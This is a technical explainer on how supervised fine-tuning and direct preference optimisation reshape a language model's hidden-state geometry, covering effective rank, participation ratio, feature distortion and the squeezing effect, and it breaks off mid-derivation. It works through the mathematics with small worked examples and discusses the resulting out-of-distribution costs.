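# How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation change a language model's representations, and the cost out of distribution

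## What is trained, what is measured, and what counts as out of distribution

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common ways to adapt a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. SFT trains the model on examples of good responses, while DPO trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Both tend to improve the model on data like the training examples, but they can sometimes make it worse on other data.

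Several groups have looked for the source of that cost in the geometry of the model's internal vectors. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reported that these vectors spread over more directions during SFT and DPO, and linked the spreading to weaker results on unfamiliar data. Other researchers describe fine-tuning as nearly the opposite, a concentration of the model on its fine-tuning distribution. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because "spread" and "concentration" each name several quantities, and some of these can change a great deal while the others do not change.

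### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state or representation, which depends on that token and all the text before it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. The final layer's vector for the last token affects behaviour most directly, because the model multiplies it by an output matrix to score every possible next token. Li and colleagues measure this vector for that reason, and because it has to contain whatever the model will use from the preceding text.

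A representation depends on both the model and the text it processes. To track how the geometry of representations changes during training, researchers run each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on the same set of probe texts and compare the resulting sets of vectors. Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, so they tracked how a model being trained as an assistant represents ordinary web text. Measurements on chat prompts could give different results for the same checkpoints.

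### The training objectives

For SFT one needs a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ with target responses $y$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each target token. This is the pretraining loss again, on a much narrower body of text. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's starting point, so only the choice of data, the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model moves.

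DPO has a longer derivation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ on human preferences and then train the language model to earn high reward. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the language model close to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any reward, the best policy under that penalty has a known form:

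$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-probabilities, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model alone, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Let $\Delta_\theta(y)$ be the log-probability of response $y$ under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The loss is then

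$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The DPO loss, unlike the SFT loss, depends on a margin between two responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, the margin is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 before training to 0.47. If training instead lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 7, the margin and the DPO loss are the same as before. The SFT loss on the preferred response would fall by 2 in the first case and rise by 2 in the second.

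The gradient of the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of $y_w$ and pushes down that of $y_l$, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks more wrongly. If the model starts as an exact copy of the reference, every pair starts with a weight of one half, and a pair's weight falls towards zero as its margin widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

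In the standard recipe, an earlier SFT stage produces the reference model, and DPO starts from that model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues advise training a reference model by maximising the likelihood of the preferred responses. Measurements of "SFT" and "DPO" therefore often come from successive stages of one pipeline, which differ in data and starting point. Comparing them mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the order.

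The usual comparison is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on its own answers rather than on a fixed set of responses. An answer earns a reward if it passes an automatic check, such as a unit test or a match with a known solution.

### In distribution and out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, but the developers hold them out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the fine-tuning data in some respect. Researchers use the term loosely, for at least four separate things. Li and colleagues apply it to data that differ in task, style or complexity.

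For a model fine-tuned on customer-service dialogues about bank accounts, similar dialogues about travel insurance would be a new topic. The same banking questions would be in a new format if they were multiple-choice or required answers in a fixed data format. Writing a program to reconcile two ledgers would be a new task. If the model could translate French before fine-tuning but no longer can, it has lost an ability, which many papers call forgetting.

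These four do not always occur together. A model that has forgotten nothing may still score badly in a new format because it answers in paragraphs where the grader expects a single letter. A new topic may not require any skill that fine-tuning changed. Loss of an ability also has a different baseline from the other three, namely the model before fine-tuning. Suppose a base model scores 40 per cent on the fine-tuning task and 60 per cent on another, and after SFT it scores 80 and 62. The improvement has failed to transfer, but the model has lost nothing. If the 60 had fallen to 55, the model would have lost some ability. Papers describe both outcomes as "poor OOD generalisation", and only a comparison with the model before fine-tuning can distinguish them.

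Real out-of-distribution test sets usually differ from the training data in several ways at once. In one experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used instruction data from AlpacaFarm as the out-of-distribution set. Both sets consist of requests to an assistant, but they differ in topic, length and house style, and the loss on AlpacaFarm responses reflects all these differences. This makes it a reasonable test of sensitivity to the data source, but not of whether the model can still do arithmetic.

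### From a cloud of vectors to a spectrum

Take $M$ probe texts, let $h_i$ be the hidden state for text $i$, and let $\mu$ be the average of these vectors. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The variance of the cloud along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top C u$. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share $p_j$ of the total variance.

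Three numbers condense the spectrum. Effective rank, under the name RankMe in much of this literature, is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

The participation ratio is

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

If $k$ directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, both formulas give exactly $k$. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes either result, whereas it raises the ordinary rank of a matrix by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) also cites a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 20, the 20 largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

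Spectral decay, or α-ReQ, is the exponent $\alpha$ in the power law $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ* (2022), estimate it by plotting the eigenvalues against their position on logarithmic axes and fitting a line with slope $-\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ means that variance drops off faster and is concentrated in fewer directions.

For example, if a cloud has four directions with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.1) = 0.94$ and the effective rank is $e^{0.94} = 2.56$. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is $1/0.52 = 1.92$. A more even cloud has a higher effective rank, a higher participation ratio and a smaller exponent.

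| Variance shares | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Decay exponent, fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.79 | 3.57 | 0.51 |

Effective rank and the participation ratio usually move together, but they can move in opposite directions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a reanalysis of how alike the responses of different language models are, notes that effective rank is more sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues because it uses entropy. For example, if two directions each hold half the variance, both measures equal 2. If training then raises one direction's share to 0.72 and spreads the remaining 0.28 evenly over 28 directions, the effective rank rises to 4.60 while the participation ratio falls to 1.92, so one team could correctly report expansion and another contraction from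 the same two checkpoints.

The name *RankMe* is also used for two different formulas, so values from different papers are not comparable until one has checked which formula each used. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *RankMe*, a paper on image models, and computed the measure from the singular values of the matrix of vectors, without subtracting the mean. Li and colleagues use the same name for the version with covariance eigenvalues. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*), and taking square roots makes the shares more even. On the two clouds in the table, the singular-value version gives 3.58 and 3.95, while the eigenvalue version gives 2.56 and 3.79. Both versions rank these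 two clouds in the same order, but the gap is much smaller with singular values.

The decay exponent has a weakness too, since it depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. In the first cloud, a line through all four eigenvalues gives 1.43, and a line through the last three gives zero. Arputharaj and colleagues warn of this sensitivity and use a fixed range that begins at the tenth eigenvalue and leaves out the last tenth of the spectrum. That makes their models comparable with one another, but a change confined to the nine directions with the largest eigenvalues would not affect their exponent.

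Sample size matters as well. With too few probe texts the participation ratio comes out too low, since $M$ vectors cannot fill more than $M$ directions. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the naive estimate. When the researcher can read every coordinate of the hidden state, as in an open language model, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

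With 100 probe texts, a true value of 100 is measured as about 50 and a true value of 200 as about 67, so a doubling looks like an increase of about a third. Li and colleagues say their own spectral measures need roughly 10,000 samples.

None of these numbers alone shows whether a representation is good. In the theory of Agrawal and colleagues, a large $\alpha$ slows learning on later tasks and a small $\alpha$ loosens the bound on generalisation error, so the best values are near 1. Garrido and colleagues found that high effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance in their image models, and they advise against using it to compare models trained by different methods. A rise in effective rank after fine-tuning shows that the representation's shape has changed, but we need separate evidence to tell whether the change is damage or improvement.

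### Comparing one checkpoint with another

The spectrum describes a single cloud of representations. To test whether fine-tuning has rearranged the representations, one compares the clouds that the same texts produce before and after fine-tuning.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score between two such sets. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states before and after, one row per text, each with its mean subtracted. The linear version is

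$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It compares the pattern of similarities among texts: if the same pairs of texts lie close together in both clouds, the score is near 1. It can be near 1 even when the two clouds point in quite different directions.

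Principal angles compare directions. Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be the $k$ leading eigenvectors before fine-tuning, and let the columns of $V$ be the $k$ leading eigenvectors after it. The singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles. An angle of zero means the two subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90 degrees means some direction in one is perpendicular to everything in the other. Projector overlap is the average of the squared cosines, $\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2/k$. Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at a right angle have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees and an overlap of 0.5. Chance overlap is tiny in high dimensions. For example, two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 0.002 on average.

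The choice of $k$ matters because the leading $k$-dimensional subspace is not always unique. In the cloud with shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the three smallest eigenvalues are equal, so the second direction is arbitrary. A little noise can rotate it by 90 degrees, and a study with $k=2$ would then report a large rotation that reflects only the noise.

### Three meanings of concentration

A claim that a model "concentrates on the fine-tuning distribution" can mean that its representations use fewer directions. It can also refer to a mean shift, in which the average representation moves towards the region where texts from the training domain lie, so that the later layers represent a question about history, say, a little more like a banking query. Or it can refer to subspace rotation, in which variance moves into directions that distinguish among training examples and away from those that distinguished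 among other texts.

Effective rank as defined above measures only the number of directions in use. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state, the mean moves from $\mu$ to $\mu + c$, and each difference $(h_i + c) - (\mu + c)$ still equals $h_i - \mu$. The covariance matrix is therefore unchanged, and so is everything computed from it, including effective rank.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning rotates every hidden state by the same orthogonal matrix $Q$. The differences become $Q(h_i - \mu)$ and the covariance becomes $QCQ^\top$. If $v$ was an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $Qv$ is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same $\lambda$, because $QCQ^\top Qv = QCv = \lambda Qv$. Every direction has changed and every eigenvalue has survived. The effective rank of the first cloud in the table stays at 2.56 whether its dominant direction separates topics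 or separates polite requests from rude ones. Participation ratio and spectral decay stay put for the same reason. (They also ignore a uniform shrinking of the whole cloud, which multiplies all eigenvalues by one factor and leaves the shares alone.)

Such changes can greatly affect behaviour. The output matrix $W$ multiplies the final hidden state, so a common shift $c$ adds the same vector $Wc$ to the next-token scores on every prompt, whether or not the prompt is related to the training data. Rotating the hidden states without adjusting $W$ to match would scramble the model's predictions.

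A measure of spread is meant to be insensitive in this way. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue that any score of how evenly a cloud fills its space should ignore the mean and stay constant under rotation. They criticise a popular alternative, the average cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors, because it depends heavily on the mean. This matters in practice because language models' vectors are far from the origin. In the older model GPT-2, Rudman and colleagues found mean coordinates ranging from −32 to 198. Effective rank also depends on the mean if the vectors are not centred first. If the second cloud in the table is given a total variance of 1 and moved a distance of 2 from the origin along its first direction, its uncentred effective rank drops from 3.79 to 1.65, even though its shape is unchanged.

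| Measure | Variance packs into fewer directions | Every vector shifts by the same amount | Every vector rotates in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, participation ratio, spectral decay (centred) | changes | no change | no change |
| Effective rank (uncentred) | changes | changes | no change |
| Average cosine similarity | unreliable | changes | no change |
| Linear CKA, before against after | changes | no change | no change |
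| Principal angles, projector overlap (centred) | may not change | no change | changes |
| Distance between the two means | no change | changes | usually changes |

The proof for the mean shift assumes that every vector moves by the same amount. If fine-tuning moves some kinds of text and not others, the shift also changes the variance. The covariance of equal-sized groups pooled together is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of the group means, an identity that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* applies to groups of responses from different models. Suppose half of the texts in the second cloud, which has total variance 1, shift by a distance of 2 along the first direction. If both halves started with the same mean and spread, the pooled shares of variance go from 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, and the effective rank falls from 3.79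 to 2.56, although neither half has changed shape. If the shift were instead in a fifth direction, in which the cloud had no variance before, the effective rank would rise to 3.89. A probe set of web pages is also a mixture of groups, so its effective rank may change because groups of pages move apart or together, as well as because of changes within the groups.

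## What theory predicts for the two objectives

Existing theory does not derive these geometric changes from the fine-tuning loss. The best-known result relevant to SFT describes a linear model with a newly added output layer. Most analysis of DPO concerns output probabilities, which can change a great deal while the hidden states stay the same. Still, each result identifies a way that training on some texts could harm performance on others, and most can be shown with an example small enough to work by hand.

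### Feature distortion in a linear model

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image classifier. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, while linear probing trains only the output layer, or head, and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Full fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy in distribution, and they studied when it would do worse out of distribution.

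Their theory uses the prediction $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ turns an input into features and the vector $v$ is the head. With training inputs as the rows of $X$, targets $Y$ and a squared-error loss, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If an input $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient does not change its features $Bu$. But the head multiplies the features of all inputs, so any change to it alters predictions everywhere. Fine-tuning fits the head to the updated features of the training inputs, and the model then applies that head to features that training did not update. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

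The smallest case has two input coordinates and one feature. Let the pretrained features be $B = (1, 1)$ and the correct function be $y = x_1 + x_2$, so that a head of exactly 1 would be right everywhere. All training inputs lie on the first axis (take $x = (1,0)$ with target 1), and the head starts at 0. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and with $r = 1 - v b_1$ for the remaining error,

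$$\dot v = 2 r b_1, \qquad \dot b_1 = 2 r v, \qquad \dot b_2 = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays constant at its starting value of 1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$. These two conditions give $b_1^2 = (1+\sqrt 5)/2$, so $b_1 = 1.272$ and $v = 0.786$. On the input $(0,1)$ the model predicts $0.786 \times 1 = 0.786$, although the right answer is 1. Linear probing ends with $v = 1$ and predicts correctly on both axes.

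Stopping early would not help, because the head climbs steadily from 0 to 0.786 and the prediction on the second axis is even further off at every earlier moment. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for perfect pretrained features: full fine-tuning has a positive error outside the span of the training data at all times, while linear probing has none. Their lower bound on the error grows with

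$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

which measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$. A random or zero head is usually far away.

That suggests a remedy of training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything, which practitioners had already done for other reasons. In the two-coordinate case, the first stage sets $v = 1$, which brings the training error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing. When the pretrained features are imperfect, the second stage still has errors to correct, but it starts from a nearly correct head and needs to move the features less. The proof covers only perfect features.

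The experiments used ten image data sets that differ from the fine-tuning data, for instance photographs, clip art and paintings for a model fine-tuned on sketches.

| Method | Average accuracy in distribution | Average accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. Summed over the ten sets, linear probing leads full fine-tuning by 69 percentage points, and 60 come from the sketch experiment and two hard variants of the ImageNet collection. Full fine-tuning did better on the two sets built to resemble the training data closely, as the theory predicts. It also did better out of distribution, by 71 to 66 per cent, in an experiment that started from a weaker pretrained model.

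Kumar and colleagues also measured the distortion. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the out-of-distribution features would hardly move if the new images had little in common with the training images. In the real network they moved almost 90 per cent as far as the in-distribution features. The two-stage method moved both by about 0.001, which is better evidence for the practical advice to start with a good head than for the precise mechanism.

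### What carries over to language models

SFT normally keeps the model's output matrix, which pretraining fitted together with the features, instead of adding a new head. The main source of distortion in the theorem is therefore missing. In the two-coordinate case, starting the head at 0.9 instead of 0 makes it end at 0.954 and reduces the error on the second axis from 0.214 to 0.046. The original theory fits reward models better, because developers usually build them by adding a new linear layer to a fine-tuned language model, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. DPO trains the language model without adding that layer.

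A pretrained head doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the fine-tuning targets may differ from the pretrained model's outputs. Suppose the head starts at 1 and the features at $(1,1)$, so the model outputs 1 on both axes, and the fine-tuning target on the first axis is 2. Full fine-tuning raises the head and the first feature together until each equals $\sqrt 2$, which raises the output on the second axis from 1 to about 1.414. Training only the head raises that output to 2, while training only the features leaves it at 1.

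The best result depends on what the model should do on the second axis. If the new behaviour should transfer, the right answer is 2 and training only the head is best. If the second axis stands for an old ability that the model should keep, the right answer is 1 and training only the head is worst. Kumar and colleagues assume that the same function is correct for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so their theorem is about transfer and does not rank the methods by how much forgetting they cause.

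The theorem also requires test inputs with some component perpendicular to all the training inputs. This condition is hard to meet at the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a fine-tuning set contains far more tokens than that. The training data will vary little in some directions, and features there will change slowly, but probably none will stay exactly fixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by approximating the network as linear in its weights. The "input" then has one coordinate per weight, and there are many more weights than examples. They leave that extension open, along with non-linear activations and different learning rates for different layers.

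### How one training example affects other text

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, take up the weight-based view for language models. They ask how one gradient step on a training input $x_u$ changes the model's predictions on another input $x_o$. For a single predicted token and a small learning rate $\eta$, the vector of changes in log-probability is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u).$$

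For SFT, $G$ is the predicted distribution on the training input minus a vector with a 1 at the target token and 0s elsewhere, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. The matrix $K$ is the product of the gradients of the two inputs' logits (next-token scores), and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the logits for the other. $A$ keeps the probabilities summing to one.

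The two-coordinate model has a simple version of $K$:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = (Bx_o)(Bx_u) + v^2\, x_o^\top x_u.$$

The first term comes from updating the head and the second from updating the features. The second term is zero for inputs on different axes. At the start of training, a step affects both axes equally, with $K = 1$ for each. By the end, $K$ is 2.24 for the training axis and 1.27 for the other. This difference is the feature distortion in the previous example.

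In a language model, the part of $K$ that comes from the output matrix is the inner product of the two hidden states, $h_o^\top h_u$, times the identity matrix. This ties the influence of one text on another to the spectrum. If the hidden states have mean zero and we draw two texts independently, the average squared inner product is $\sum_j \lambda_j^2$. Dividing by the square of the average squared length gives

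$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2} = \frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}}.$$

The typical inner product, relative to the vectors' squared length, is therefore about 0.22 for a participation ratio of 20 and 0.11 for a ratio of 80. The more directions the hidden states use, the less an update to the output matrix on one text spills over to others. Less spillover protects old abilities, but it also means that a new skill generalises less. So even this exact link does not settle whether a rise in dimensionality is good or bad for out-of-distribution performance. (Real hidden states are far from mean zero, which adds a common influence that the centred spectrum misses.)

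Li and colleagues favour the pessimistic reading. They interpret the expansion they saw during SFT as evidence that $K$ is nearly diagonal, meaning that each example mainly affects itself, and they connect this with overfitting. Ren and Sutherland's own measurements do not fit this interpretation well. They fine-tuned Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples at a time from either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, both preference data sets. Every 25 updates, they recorded the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

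The target responses became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them, and even the rejected responses, rose slightly in probability and then fell, as the effect of similar text weakened and the targets took up more of the total probability. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. A good answer to a different training question kept becoming more likely on prompts unrelated to it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains one type of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another. They also found that responses written by ChatGPT strongly affected one another regardless of meaning. If $K$ depends on style as much as content, SFT on one topic could alter answers on a distant topic written in the same style, while text in an unfamiliar format might barely change. These results cover only the likelihoods of particular responses, mostly on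 prompts from the training set, and do not measure whether the models lost any ability.

### What the DPO loss leaves free

Write $m$ for the margin of one preference pair, so that its DPO loss is $\ell = -\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $1 - \sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$. The reference model is constant, so it drops out of the gradient of each log-ratio $\Delta_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

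$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-ratios are $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$. They are equal and opposite because the loss depends only on the margin.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training brings the log-ratio to −2 for the preferred response and −6 for the rejected one, the margin is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.513. The odds of the preferred response against the rejected one rise by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. But the preferred response is now $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ times as likely as it was under the reference model.

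The missing probability has to go to responses that are not in the pair. If the reference model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.05, the new values are 0.0135 and 0.0001, and the total for all other responses has risen from 0.85 to 0.986. This pair's loss does not depend on which of those responses gain probability, so they could be better answers to the same prompt or nonsense.

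This freedom comes from the data as much as from the formula. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. If the data had enough comparisons to fix the reward differences among all possible responses to a prompt, only one constant for that prompt would remain undetermined, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would fix it. Preference data sets typically have one pair per prompt, which directly constrains only the difference between those two responses.

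The DPO loss allows the preferred response to become less likely but doesn't require it, and the gradient includes a term that increases that response's likelihood. Something else must explain why the likelihood so often falls in practice.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the fall to the way in which a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, responds to a push downwards. They analyse a classifier with fixed features in which only the output layer learns. Lowering the log-probability of token $y$ with an effective step size $s$ changes the logits as follows:

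$$z_y \to z_y - s(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

Every other token's score goes up in proportion to its current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain the most. The table shows this for four tokens with $s = 1$. The last column combines a push up on B with a push down on D.

| Token | Before | D pushed down | A pushed down | B pushed up, D pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
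| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

When training pushes down D, a token that was already unlikely, D's probability can fall by at most 0.01. But A's probability rises by 0.10, and nearly all of that comes from B and C, which the update did not target. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that the pushed token always falls and that the most likely of the remaining tokens always rises. Whether the other tokens rise or fall depends on the distribution, and they lose more when it is sharply peaked or when the pushed token is rarer. Pushing down the likely token A instead raises B, C and D. A model's own responses tend to be ones it finds likely, which offers one explanation for why DPO works better on them than on a fixed data set written by people or other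 models.

The last column shows that the argument may not carry over directly to DPO. If the push up and the push down happen in the same context, the terms in $p_i$ cancel and the preferred token's probability doubles. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. But two responses to one prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the push down happens in the context of the rejected response and the push up in the context of the preferred one, so the cancellation is no longer exact. How much squeezing remains depends on $K$ for the two contexts, which the proof does not cover.

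The experiments on Pythia and Qwen match the prediction. During DPO after SFT, every response type that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses and their paraphrases. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of its own targets by less, from −130 to −90. The responses' likelihood fell faster after more SFT, as expected if SFT sharpens the distribution and leaves the rejected responses less likely.

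They also tried a counter-intuitive fix. They included the rejected responses in the SFT stage so that those responses would no longer be unlikely when DPO began. With ChatGPT as judge, the modified model's answers won 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs of it. With Claude 3 as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. The modified models squeezed less, but they had also seen twice as many responses during SFT, so the comparison does not show that less squeezing caused the better answers.

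A later analysis, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), describes the same effect in terms of curvature. Near a minimum, each step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the error shrinks fastest where curvature is high. Pushing away from a target reverses the sign, so the factor becomes $1 + \eta\lambda$ and the error grows fastest where curvature is high. With $\eta = 0.01$, fifty steps multiply the error by 117 where the curvature is 10, but by only 1.6 where it is 1. As a remedy, the paper proposes a training method that penalises sharp curvature.

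Both analyses describe the push down one step at a time, but a full DPO run has thousands of steps in which the push up also acts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the two effects. At earlier checkpoints, they used the sign of an inner product between gradients to test whether each push was moving the model towards or away from the answers it gave at the end of training. In a Pythia model trained on UltraFeedback, the push up accounted for most of the movement on held-out prompts from the same data, and the push down showed no clear direction. On helpfulness prompts from a different data set, the push up was the main force moving the model towards its final answers at first, and the push down was later. A Qwen3 model showed a similar late transition.

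So the one-step account poorly predicts which answers DPO eventually produces on familiar prompts. It may still be right about the fall in likelihood, which Wang and colleagues' method does not measure. Their out-of-distribution result does not show damage. They suggest that the late push down may help DPO generalise, and say that the contrast between the two prompt sets does not in itself indicate better or worse performance.

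Ren and Sutherland's proof holds with the features frozen, so the output layer alone can produce squeezing while every hidden state, and hence the spectrum, stays the same. We therefore cannot infer from a sharper output distribution that the representations have narrowed, or rule out squeezing because the spectrum is stable.

### Does a contrastive loss spread hidden states out?

Li and colleagues do make a prediction about hidden states. Contrastive training, as used for image models in methods such as SimCLR, teaches a network to give similar vectors to two versions of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. Earlier work found that the complexity of the representations grows during such training. Li and colleagues observe that the DPO loss can take the same form, and they attribute the rise in effective rank that they measured during DPO to this parallel. With $\hat r(y)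 = \beta\Delta_\theta(y)$,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big) = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(y_w)} + e^{\hat r(y_l)}},$$

which is a contrastive loss with one negative example.

The algebra is correct: dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\hat r(y_w)}$ gives the logistic function. But this identity holds for any two scores. The Bradley–Terry loss for training a separate reward model has the same form, as does any logistic loss on the difference between two scores. If the form were enough to raise effective rank, all of these losses would raise it too.

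SimCLR scores a pair of images by the similarity of their representation vectors and uses other images as negatives, so lowering the loss directly moves the representations of different images apart. DPO scores a response by its log-probability relative to the reference model, and its negative is another response to the same prompt. No term in the DPO loss compares the hidden states of different prompts.

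A simple case shows how little the loss fixes. Suppose each response is a single token, $a$ preferred and $b$ rejected, and the output matrix stays frozen with rows $w_a$ and $w_b$ for the two tokens. The normalising terms cancel, and the margin is

$$m = \beta\,(w_a - w_b)^\top (h - h_{\text{ref}}),$$

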